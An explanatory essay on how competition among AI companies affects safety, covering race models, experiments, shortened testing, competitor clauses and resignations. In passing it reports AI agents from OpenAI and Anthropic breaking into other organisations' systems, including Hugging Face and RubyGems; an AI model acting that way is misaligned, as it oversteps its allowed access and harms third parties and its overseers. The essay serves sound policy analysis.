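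The leader cuts its safety because the second team could overtake it, though the second team never does. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but the derivation uses only the second team's. A company that would be happy to see its rival succeed must therefore still cut its safety if the rival badly wants not to lose. This is a problem for a careful company that plans to lead the field, because its own good intentions don't affect D/e. It can be safer only by getting further ahead or by making second place more acceptable to its rivals.

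It also matters whether companies think the race can be won. If first place brings only a few weeks of extra sales, e is small, and the leader can be completely safe with a narrow lead. Persuading a company that it must win no matter what raises e. If companies believe that the winner will dominate the world, e is close to 1, and the same narrow lead allows very little safety.

Adding teams makes the race more dangerous because it shrinks the leader's average advantage. In the model, each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. The capabilities of n teams divide that range into n + 1 intervals of equal average length. The gap between the best two teams is one of these intervals, so it averages µ/(n + 1). If µ is 1, the average gap is 1/3 for two teams, 1/4 for three and 1/6 for five. If e is also 1, the chances of disaster are 67%, 75% and 83%.

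### Can teams know too much?

Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know their own capability but not their rivals', and teams that know neither. They thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to the second case, because researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be or which approach would work.

Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
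|---|---|---|---|
| µ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| µ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

If neither team knows its own or its rival's capability, the race is like a coin toss, and taking slightly less care improves a team's odds only slightly. In these two examples, the improvement is never worth the added risk. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks if it is weak, but a weak team wins only if its rival is also weak. If both teams know both capabilities, a strong team also cuts safety when it sees a rival close behind, and close races are more common than races between two weak teams.

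Throughout the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, it is safest if no team knows any team's capability, including its own. The abstract also says that the danger increases the more teams know, but in the lower row of the table, knowing everyone's capability is safer than knowing only one's own. Armstrong and colleagues make the same qualification later in their report.

Adding teams can also reduce the risk. When teams know only their own capability, and skill matters much more than cutting corners, a larger field makes the winner less likely to be weak and therefore reckless. With e at 0.5 and µ at 6, the risk falls from 2.1% with two teams to 0.5% with five.

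AI companies fall between the last two columns, because they can see how rivals' released systems perform but not how unreleased ones do. The model gives them a reason to keep quiet about how capable their unreleased systems are, but no reason to hide the dangers they have found or how they test for them. But *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a model in which secrecy about capabilities makes mutual slowing harder to sustain.

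### Why do companies hurry?

A company may go fast because it cares who wins, because it wants revenue sooner, or because it overlooks the danger its speed creates for others. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to separate these reasons and measure their relative size.

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models three companies during a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. A company that goes slower reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but it also spends longer at each dangerous level. A catastrophe at any company destroys what all three hoped to gain. The companies also compete for a commercial prize, and arriving earlier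 improves a company's chance of winning it.

Gan calculates each company's hurdle, which is how much another month of delay must reduce the danger before the company will accept it. Danger here means the monthly rate of catastrophe, added up over the whole period. If one rule bound all three companies and maximised their joint profit, the hurdle would be 0.25% a month, the cost of getting their money a month later. For a racing company it is 8.3%, of which 0.25 percentage points come from that cost, 0.50 from the shared hazard and 7.5 from the contest for the prize.

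A company that arrives a month earlier gains 0.25% from earlier payment and 2.5% from better odds of winning, for a total of 2.75%. Its speed endangers all three companies' stakes equally, but it cares only about its own. It therefore considers a month of delay worthwhile only if the delay prevents three times as much danger, or about 8.3%. Most of the 7.5 points attributed to the contest come from the shared hazard tripling the 2.5, so the contest and the shared hazard are less separate than they appear in the sum.

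The difference between the hurdles has a huge effect on the outcome:

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| The same companies, if speed didn't affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| The same companies under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. But if Gan first makes each company count all the danger it creates, the risk falls to 33% before the contest is removed, and removing the contest then closes only 39% of the gap. The average over the two orders is 65%.

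These figures rest on assumptions, not measurements of the AI industry. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed that racing companies would spend half their computing power on research. Gan then set the strength of the contest to produce that level of spending, so the 7.5 points are what the other two motives left unexplained. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% rather than 75%, the racing hurdle falls to 1.7% and the contest's average share of the gap falls to 44%. If that chance is below about 12%, the calibration stops working, because the other two motives alone would push companies beyond the assumed speed.

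Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 5% to 10%. Those surveys were not about a full-speed takeoff, which should be more dangerous, but someone who shares the researchers' optimism could reasonably doubt that the race is the main problem. The conclusion that racing companies go much faster than is best even for themselves is better supported, because it holds in both of Gan's main cases. That comparison counts only the companies' own stakes, leaving out the deaths of people who own no shares in them and the benefits to customers of getting better AI sooner.

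Gan's model also suggests that requiring companies to devote more computing power to safety would still leave a high risk of catastrophe. If all three companies had to use 25% of their computing power for safety instead of 5%, they would use the rest for capability research. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, or to 4% if a common rule also set their speed. Gan expects that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six companies signed in September 2026, won't slow the race, because its terms include controls and audits but no limit on speed.

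Gan's conclusion about sharing findings seems to conflict with Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information. In Gan's model, if every company published its capability findings at once, all of them would slow to the pace of the common rule. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, companies with equal capabilities would take no precautions at all, since the leader's advantage would be zero. The results differ because Armstrong and colleagues' teams can always get ahead by taking less care, while in Gan's version of open source, rivals receive every advance immediately, so nobody can get ahead. Real companies publish late and keep some findings to themselves, so they would probably fall between the two models.

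### More companies, more danger?

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, consider the effect of spreading a fixed pool of resources over more companies. Each company divides its money and staff between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which reduces the risk of catastrophe. With more companies, a larger share of the pool goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

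They also find a critical market size, beyond which companies race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that they do this "because other firms are racing." A catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so it might as well try to win. Likewise, in the two-company game with risks of 30% and 40%, each company expects to lose 1 if both race, but a company that stopped on its own would expect to lose 3. Executives may therefore sincerely warn about AI, ask the government to restrain the whole industry, and go on building.

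In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two companies, 75% with three and 81% with four. With each new company, the others have one more rival to take the prize from, and each company has reason to consider a smaller share of the total danger. These figures apply if the total danger at a given speed stays the same however many companies there are. If each new company adds its own danger instead, companies may slow down, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

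In three models with different assumptions, then, more competitors mostly mean more danger. These results cast doubt on the idea that another careful company makes the field safer simply by joining it. They don't show that governments should merge AI companies, because the models don't account for the fact that a single company would have no rival to check its power.

According to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving companies more resources always brings AGI forward, but the effect on safety depends on how many companies there are. Below the critical market size, more resources can also make AGI safer, because a company with more computing power can put more into both speed and safety. In that case, limiting computing power could make AGI less safe.

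The models differ on what happens if one company slows down. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect its competitors to slow down too, if the company can convincingly commit to slowing down. In Gan's model, when one company nearly stops capability research, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35% of their computing power. That achieves 27% of what a common rule would. If the prize were smaller compared with what every surviving company keeps, the rivals might even speed up in response to a slight slowdown.

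Competition can make companies release models too early or too late. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that an advantage for the first company to release a model can lead to premature release, especially if the companies' technologies are similar. But a company may also hold back to let a rival take the risks of experimenting, and then learn from the results.

### What do people do in an AI race?

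*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) describes an online experiment in which people were paired up and each played a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose either a safe step, which moved them forward by 1.0, or an unsafe step, which moved them forward by 1.5. An unsafe step also earned 1.4 points more, whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that it had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so nobody knew which round would be the last.

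The player who moved further won 100 points, and players who tied split them. Winners and tied players could then lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of this was the proportion of their steps that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 60% group, for example, a player who won with half of their steps unsafe had a 30% chance of losing everything. The loser kept the points from each round and faced no such risk.

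Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people, and their main analysis covers 2,888 decisions that 338 of them made from the second round onward. The data supported neither of the two preregistered hypotheses. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their appetite for risk, measured in a separate test, did not predict how often they chose unsafe steps.

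Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group after seeing that people weren't behaving as their original model predicted. The paper is unclear about how this group's behavior differed. One caption reports more unsafe steps in the two higher-risk groups, but the regression estimates and the discussion indicate the opposite. The experiment is therefore poor evidence about whether a larger private risk makes people more careful.

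Its best-known finding, the one in the title, came from a later exploration of the data. After a round in which both players had taken safe steps, players who were further behind were more likely to choose an unsafe one. When the analysis accounted for each player's first choice, the odds of an unsafe step rose by about a third for every step a player was behind. That result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out the first choice (p = 0.113). After a round in which a player had taken an unsafe step, the pattern disappeared and may have reversed.

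The evidence that players copied each other is somewhat better. After a safe step, a player's odds of taking an unsafe one next were almost twice as high if their opponent had just taken an unsafe step. The opponent's last step mattered in all four of the main regressions that included it. In Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered analysis, though, the odds were only about a third higher, and the result just missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). These results show an association rather than a cause, because both players' choices also depended on everything that had happened earlier in the race.

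Fernández Domingos and Han attribute the unsafe steps of players who were behind to a fear of falling behind. But the rules gave these players a good reason to take chances even if they weren't afraid. Unsafe steps left them no worse off if they lost anyway, and they had a chance at the prize if they caught up. The result is useful to the extent that a small AI company with little to lose may reason the same way. But a company whose model helped start a pandemic would harm everyone, and nobody in this experiment could harm others that way, a limitation Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge.

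### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) repeated the game with language models and added races with up to five players. Fernández Domingos and Han co-wrote the paper, so it wasn't an independent check. Before interpreting the models' choices, the researchers tested whether the models understood the game. Models that recalled the rules well could still fail to keep track of the race or calculate their expected earnings. Some changed their behaviour when the researchers gave them the correct arithmetic or asked them to answer in a different form, although the rules were the same.

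The seven models Pham and colleagues tested had no common strategy. Two models could choose unsafe steps about equally often but respond quite differently to a rival's last move or to falling behind. Adding players had no consistent effect. They therefore warn against treating a model's choices in the game as a measure of its general safety. Anyone using language models as stand-ins for company executives should be at least as cautious, because the choices of a model that has lost track of who is ahead are weak evidence of how people respond to being behind.

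### What do these games leave out?

Real companies can talk to one another, lobby for laws, lose employees who disapprove and change their plans when a test goes badly. Most of these models include little or none of this. In most of them, a company can also make its AI safer only by giving up speed. In practice safety and speed sometimes go together, because an AI system that reliably does what its developer intends is also a better product. When they do, cutting safety is less attractive than the models imply.

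Both models leave out customers who will pay for safety, which is a particularly important omission. In Gan's model, companies use whatever computing power they have left to serve customers, but the revenue doesn't affect their decisions. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a careful team's only reward for its care is a better chance that its own AI will work. But a bank or hospital might well choose an AI model because its developer had tested it more thoroughly, and an insurer might charge that developer less.

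Suppose that in the two-company game, a careful company earns an extra reward from such customers unless there is a disaster. With risks of 10% and 20%, a reward of 3 is enough to make a company match a careful rival. A company needs a little over 3.3, a third of the prize, to stay careful even when its rival races.

Customers may well pay that much for a model that won't leak their data or delete their files. They have less reason to pay to protect strangers from a pandemic, and they can't reward either kind of protection unless they can tell which companies provide it.

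## What has competition done to safety practice at AI companies?

If customers can't tell which companies protect strangers from a disaster, we would expect companies in a hurry to cut that protection first. There is some evidence that they have. But a company can also spend less time on safety for reasons other than competition. Its managers may be disorganised or think the danger is exaggerated, or its testers may have found a quicker method. To blame competition, we need some sign that the company would have taken more care with fewer rivals, such as a launch brought forward to beat another company, or an account from someone present when the decision was made.

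### Less time for testing

In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into one week to meet a May launch date its leaders had already chosen. One source complained that staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe to launch. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but conceded that the launch had been stressful.

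There is fairly good evidence for the deadline, but the reason for it is less clear. GPT-4o came out the day before Google's annual developer conference, which suggests that competition played a part, though managers also impose deadlines in industries without serious rivals.

In April 2025, the Financial Times cited sources who said that OpenAI was giving testers less than a week to check a major new model. One person who had tested GPT-4 said they had been given six months. The sources blamed pressure to release models quickly and keep ahead of competitors. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) repeated the report, along with OpenAI's denial that it was compromising on safety.

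OpenAI has another explanation for shorter testing. In its main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), it says that advances in reasoning let it produce better models more often, so it needs tests that can keep up. Automated tests now cover every frontier model. Slower investigations, such as laboratory studies or long sessions with outside experts, take place when the Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, requests them. A tester with good automated tools might therefore learn more in four days than a tester in 2023 learned in four weeks.

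This could partly explain the shorter tests, but some dangers take time to find. The Financial Times also reported that testers found some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities only after two months of work. Competition probably contributed to the shorter tests, since people who knew the process cited it as a cause, but they spoke anonymously and nobody has published the testing schedules.

### A fifth of the computing power

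In July 2023 OpenAI set up a superalignment team to work out how people could control AI much more intelligent than they are. It pledged the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people, that the team had never received close to that amount and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned that month and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then broke up the team.

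The pledge was smaller than it sounded because it covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI owned in July 2023, which would be a much smaller share of the total after several years of rapid growth. OpenAI had until 2027 to deliver, so it had arguably not broken the pledge by May 2024, but the team that was meant to receive the computing power no longer existed. OpenAI has not published what the team received or what the company spent on similar work elsewhere.

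There is good evidence that OpenAI failed to keep the pledge, but only indirect evidence that competition caused the failure. OpenAI couldn't use the team's chips to train or run its products, and competitors made those products more urgent. But a company with hundreds of millions of users would have wanted those chips even if it had no competitors.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead, the same percentage OpenAI had pledged three years earlier. The pledge was for research, not for monitoring models at work, so this doesn't fulfill it. Still, OpenAI devoted a lot of computing power to safety after its own agents broke into another company.

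### Late and missing reports

When developers release a model, they usually publish a report on the tests they ran and the dangers they found. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its report weeks later. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one, which drew criticism, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework to Allow Adjustments Based on Competitor Actions*. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and didn't need its own report. This fits the wording of its safety policy, in which it promises to publish results for "major deployments". But outsiders have to take the company's word that a deployment is minor.

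News of accidents can take even longer to get out. Rai (2026), in *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting*, says that OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems, a public software repository, in May 2026, and that researchers disclosed the attack in September. That same month, Anthropic said it had found that a Claude model had broken into another organisation's system in January. A company can't disclose an incident it hasn't noticed, but Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, admitted to Axios in September that OpenAI had no formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents, and said it was not alone in this.

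Competition is only one of several explanations for these delays. A team in a hurry may leave the report until after the launch. But fear of lawsuits or embarrassment would explain an unpublished report just as well, as would a long-standing lack of interest in documentation.

### What did the researchers who resigned say?

Researchers who leave over safety can tell us things that companies don't publish, but they often offer judgments about motives. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) reported that when Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safety team in February 2026, he wrote of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most." He might have meant commercial pressure, but the remark could apply to almost any workplace.

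Jacob Coxon, who had worked on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. According to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), he thought both were more focused on beating each other.

In Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, which translates his posts into Turkish, Coxon says that many people at OpenAI haven't really absorbed the danger to civilisation. He thinks people at Anthropic understand it well, but believe nobody else will behave responsibly and conclude that they must get there first. He calls this an arrogant gamble that a private company has no business starting. If he is right, a careful company's concern for safety can lead it to race, as the safer-hands argument gives us reason to fear.

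The best-known replies to Coxon's accusation of recklessness came from two Anthropic researchers, who largely agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, confirmed that colleagues sincerely believe AI could kill everyone and put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. He disputed the charge of bad faith and thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Fortune (2026) reported that Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, also backed some of Coxon's claims.

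Three days after Coxon resigned, Joe Benton explained why he too had recently left Anthropic. He was joining METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI risks. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) argues that competition makes every frontier company underinvest in safety, because falling behind would be too damaging. Benton declines to single out Anthropic, but thinks it was partly luck that the company had not had an accident as bad as the attack on Hugging Face. He says many safety researchers feel trapped, because less conscientious people will replace them if they stop, but they may take part in enormous harm if they carry on.

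Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before any of his equity would have vested, so he gave up a good deal of money to speak out. Benton's new job gives him a stake in independent evaluation, though he presumably took the job because he already believed in such evaluation. The two are not unusual. In July more than 1,100 employees of frontier companies, including co-founders of Anthropic, had signed a letter asking the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI, according to Fortune (2026).

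All this is good evidence that people inside the companies feel competitive pressure, but weaker evidence of what that pressure did. Neither Coxon nor Benton named a test that Anthropic skipped or a safeguard it removed because of a rival, and a sceptic could say that people who already feared AI would have been unhappy however fast development went.

### The competitor clauses

Companies have described one effect of competition in their own policies through competitor clauses, under which a developer may relax its safeguards if a rival has weaker ones. OpenAI added such a clause to its framework on 15 April 2025.

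OpenAI may lower its safety requirements in an area of dangerous capability if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has built or released a High or Critical system in that area without comparable safeguards. A High model makes an existing danger considerably worse, for instance by helping a novice to make a known biological weapon, while a Critical model creates a danger without precedent. High models normally need adequate safeguards before release, and Critical ones also need them during development. Before lowering these requirements, OpenAI must judge that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must acknowledge the change publicly. It must also remain more protective than the other developer and share information to back this up, "in order to avoid a race to the bottom on safety".

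Fortune (2025) summarised OpenAI's clause as saying that the company would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had released a similar one. The clause is narrower, because a similar model with good safeguards wouldn't trigger it. Fortune also noted that OpenAI had previously refused to release anything above medium risk. But that limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so the new promise to sufficiently reduce the risk of High models is vaguer but may not be much weaker.

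OpenAI's reason for the clause is that once criminals can freely use a rival's unprotected model, they don't need OpenAI's, and OpenAI's safeguards may do little except inconvenience honest customers. This is the replaceability argument again, and it is strongest in cases like this one. But it still assumes that the two models are equally useful to a criminal and that nobody can withdraw the rival's.

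A less noticed passage of the same policy lets the Safety Advisory Group consider risks from other companies' models when it decides whether OpenAI's safeguards are sufficient. The three conditions don't apply to that passage, so OpenAI could take a rival's carelessness into account without formally using the competitor clause or telling anyone. It is hard for outsiders to know whether OpenAI has ever done so.

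Google DeepMind's clause is looser. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company described certain protections as recommendations for the whole industry and said that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers did the same. It reasoned that some protections do society little good unless everybody uses them. This argument is most convincing for the security of model weights, since a thief choosing between equally capable models will steal the one with the weakest security. It is less convincing for a safeguard that stops Google's own model from attacking someone.

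Anthropic changed its safety practice the most. Its original Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, committed it to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. Version 3.0, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic would now pause for lack of adequate safeguards only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that it would help nobody if Anthropic stopped training models while competitors were racing ahead. On this view, if the careful developers pause, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful ones can no longer study the most capable models. In place of the pledge, Anthropic promised to publish regular risk reports and a plan for its safety work.

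An earlier version of Anthropic's policy already allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to create the same danger without equivalent protection. But that exception for a reckless rival is very different from a rule that applies only to a clear leader. The typical lead on Epoch AI's index lasts about seven weeks. If every company followed Anthropic's rule and nobody regarded seven weeks as significant, none of them would have to pause, however dangerous their models became.

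Companies sometimes do more than their policies require. Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run in the autumn of 2026 although it was not clearly obliged to. OpenAI would have to announce any use of its clause and does not appear to have done so, and it spent the same months tightening its safeguards. The clauses are therefore strong evidence that competition has changed companies' promises, but rather weak evidence that it has changed their behavior.

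OpenAI's models also developed faster than its framework. In April 2025 the company wrote that it expected, though it did not promise, to update the policy again before any of its models reached the Critical level. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that by August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the policy, much of which dated from 2023. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was Critical in cybersecurity. Eight weeks later it released GPT-6.1 Terra, a second Critical model, to ordinary paying users at a dollar per million input tokens (the chunks of text a model reads). OpenAI said Terra kept the protections it had built for Astra, but Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI’s Critical cyber threshold* (2026) still explained the Critical level using the April 2025 version of the policy.

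### How everyone's safeguards could slip

Suppose three companies have clauses like OpenAI's and safeguards that block 90% of harmful requests. If a fourth releases a dangerous model whose safeguards block only 50%, the other three may all drop to just over 50%, but no lower, because each has promised to stay above the fourth. So if companies know exactly how careful their rivals are, the least careful company determines how far the others can lower their safeguards.

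AI companies don't know exactly how strict their rivals' safeguards are, and this can cause safety standards to fall. Suppose companies A and B both block 90% of harmful requests, but each thinks the other blocks only 80%. If each keeps what it believes is a five-point lead, both will drop to 85%.

| Turn | What the company believes | What it does | Real levels, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A thinks B blocks 80% | A drops to 85% | 85%, 90% |
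| 2 | B thinks A blocks 75% | B drops to 80% | 85%, 80% |
| 3 | A thinks B blocks 70% | A drops to 75% | 75%, 80% |
| 4 | B thinks A blocks 65% | B drops to 70% | 75%, 70% |

Both companies have kept their promise as they understand it, and each can sincerely tell the public that it is the more careful of the two. Neither would have moved if they had had accurate information.

The condition about overall risk doesn't reliably stop the decline either. If the risk of a catastrophic attack is 10%, and each company regards an increase of up to a tenth of the existing risk as too small to be meaningful, the first company to relax its safeguards can raise the risk to 11%. The next compares its contribution with 11% rather than 10%, and after five companies have done this the risk could be about 16%.

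OpenAI's demand for rigorous confirmation is meant to prevent mistakes like A's and B's. But in *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI complains that it increasingly makes important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". If so, it will seldom be able to confirm what the clause requires. The clause would then be harmless unless OpenAI relaxed its standard of confirmation in a commercial emergency, which would make the clause dangerous.

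A conditional promise such as "I will be careful if you are" can help both sides reach the better result in the two-company game where trust decided the outcome. A company could, for example, promise to add an expensive safeguard as soon as two rivals agreed to match it. But the existing clauses mostly allow companies to lower their safety standards, and they don't require anyone to raise them when a rival behaves well.

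### How a race to the top is supposed to work

Amodei accepts that commercial competition drives a race to the bottom, but thinks companies can also push each other towards safer practice. When a company publishes a safety technique, others can easily use it. A company known for responsible behaviour attracts researchers who could work anywhere, and customers and journalists may start asking its rivals why they don't do the same. If one company publishes a detailed account of its risks, the public can judge all of them better. Amodei compares this process to Adam Smith's invisible hand because nobody has to coordinate it.

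He describes the recruiting channel best. He asks new hires to tell the companies they turned down which practice won them over. Once a few have done so, he writes, other companies become much more interested in that practice "almost without fail".

This could well work, because a handful of sought-after researchers can matter more to a company than thousands of customers. But the only evidence of how often it does is Amodei's own account, and he can't observe why another company changed its practices. Mowshowitz, who likes the idea on the whole, says that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may name whichever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about, giving its rivals a false impression of what recruits care about. He thinks the effects are usually good even then. Still, a company could end up copying the practices that sound best in interviews, which may not be the ones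 that reduce risk the most.

If companies copy one another's good ideas because a respected competitor has made them look reasonable, they can also copy one another's excuses for the same reason. By the time OpenAI adopted its competitor clause, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already had broadly similar provisions.

### Did companies copy each other's safety frameworks?

Safety frameworks are the most promising evidence for a race to the top. METR proposed the idea, Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI (2023) followed on 18 December. Google DeepMind published its own in May 2024. A dozen companies had one by the end of 2025, though no American law had required one until that year.

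OpenAI acknowledges some of the copying in footnotes. It says that its Capability Reports and Safeguards Reports, which its staff prepare before a release decision, parallel those in Anthropic's policy. It also credits Meta with helping to inspire its criteria for deciding which dangers to track. People also carry ideas between companies. Dylan Scandinaro left Anthropic's safety staff to become OpenAI's head of preparedness in February 2026, according to VKTR.

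Companies certainly did some copying, but it is harder to say whether they did it to compete for staff and customers, because governments were also asking them to publish safety policies. Britain asked leading developers to do so before its summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set. Several frameworks appeared just before the Paris summit. OpenAI published a progress report on its summit commitments that week (OpenAI, 2025), which it is unlikely to have done only to attract recruits.

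xAI missed the deadline and published a draft. It then missed its own date for the final version and finished it in August 2025. Had competition for talent been enough by itself, one might expect the companies with the worst reputations to hurry the most.

Laws have since begun to shape safety policies too. OpenAI wrote a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to satisfy California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice. It covers risks of more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage in a single incident, whereas the Preparedness Framework covers risks of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, and the passage containing that rule makes no exception for what rivals do. Legislators therefore deserve more credit than the race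 to the top for getting OpenAI to write down a lower threshold for harm than it had chosen for itself.

But California largely required what the leading developers were already doing, and perhaps legislators could write such a law only because companies had shown that frameworks were practical. If so, the race to the top helped by giving the government something to copy. This seems to me the most plausible reading of the episode, though it makes voluntary practice a first step towards rules and not a substitute for them.

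The embedded evaluators are a cleaner test of competition's effect. No law required Anthropic to admit them when Amodei committed to it in September 2026, and Sam Altman promised almost at once that OpenAI would do the same. A rival's public challenge seems to have prompted his promise, since he framed it as a match. But Altman had other reasons to look responsible, because the resignations came that same week and the break-in at Hugging Face had happened two months earlier. Such a promise is also easy to keep until an evaluator asks to see something embarrassing.

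OpenAI has been less keen on mandatory outside checks. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed to its efforts to weaken or defeat bills in Massachusetts and elsewhere that would have required independent audits. A company that matches its rival's voluntary promise but opposes a law requiring the same thing is probably competing for reputation. That fits Amodei's theory but also suggests a limit to it, because a company can win a contest for reputation without accepting a check it might fail.

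Accidents may have improved safety practice more than rivals' good examples have. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says that since the Hugging Face incident it has cut off frontier models from the live internet during training, monitored all internal uses that involve tools, and required a safety review before a model moves to its next stage. The company admits that this slows its releases, and it doesn't mention a rival's example as a reason for the changes.

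### Can outsiders rank the companies?

The best-known public comparison of AI companies' safety practices is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that called in 2023 for a pause in AI development. For the December 2025 edition, the institute used public documents and a questionnaire for the companies to gather evidence on 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and information sharing. Eight outside experts graded each company, and the institute averaged their grades.

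Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+, and Google DeepMind got a C. xAI, Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba each got a D or D−. No company got better than a D for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI more capable than people.

The three companies competing hardest for first place scored best, which is hard to square with a simple race to the bottom. The result would fit game-theoretic models in which a weak competitor takes more risks because it has less to lose. But the leaders are also richer and more closely watched, and they have more staff to write the documents that graders read. An index like this mostly measures what companies disclose, so a company with long reports and mediocre safeguards could outscore one whose safeguards are good but undocumented.

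The panel also had only eight experts, and an institute that wants AI development to slow down has an interest in low grades. The grades predate the accidents of 2026 and Anthropic's weaker pledge. They are useful for embarrassing companies that publish nothing, which may make the race to the top work a little better. But they don't show whether a company would have earned a higher grade with fewer rivals.

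### The Boeing 737 MAX

We have to look at another industry for an example of how competition can be shown to be a cause. In 2010 Airbus announced a version of its A320 airliner with engines that used much less fuel. By the following summer American Airlines, long a loyal Boeing customer, was about to order hundreds of Airbus aircraft. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aeroplane, but decided instead to put larger engines on the 737, a 1960s design, because that would be ready sooner.

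The new engines sat further forward and tended to push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software to push it back down, and let the software rely on a single sensor. Airlines did not want to pay for simulator training, so Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of a million dollars per aircraft if regulators required the training. That gave Boeing a reason to play down the software, and the pilots' manual did not mention it. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings led the software to force two aircraft into dives, and 346 people died.

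After an investigation, a US House committee concluded in 2020 that pressure to compete with the new Airbus had led Boeing to cut costs and protect its schedule at the expense of safety. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had conspired to deceive the aviation regulator. We can trace this case from Airbus's new plane to Boeing's decision, then to the contract with Southwest and the missing page in the manual. No case in the public record on AI is documented nearly as completely.

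Boeing had only one serious competitor, so having few companies in a market does not guarantee caution. Its regulator had delegated much of the checking to Boeing's own employees. However, Airbus faced the same competition without building the same fault into its aircraft, and fatal accidents fell steeply during the two companies' decades of rivalry. Competition made the dangerous choice attractive, but Boeing's managers and a weak regulator allowed it.

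Investigators learned most of this from internal messages they could demand after people had died. With AI it would be better not to wait.

### The missing numbers

The most useful figure would be how much money, staff and computing power each company devotes to safety, as a share of what it devotes to making its models more capable. If a company's share repeatedly fell after a rival released a stronger model, that would be good evidence of a race to the bottom. A rise after a rival announced a better safety practice would be good evidence for Amodei's side. The 20% overhead for OpenAI's monitoring is one of the few such figures anyone has published, but it is a single number and can't show a trend.

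Companies would have to agree on what counts as safety spending. Work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably is both safety research and product development, so a company could double its reported spending by reclassifying existing work. An auditor could partly address this by counting only work with no commercial value, such as testing whether a model would help someone make biological weapons, and listing the rest separately.

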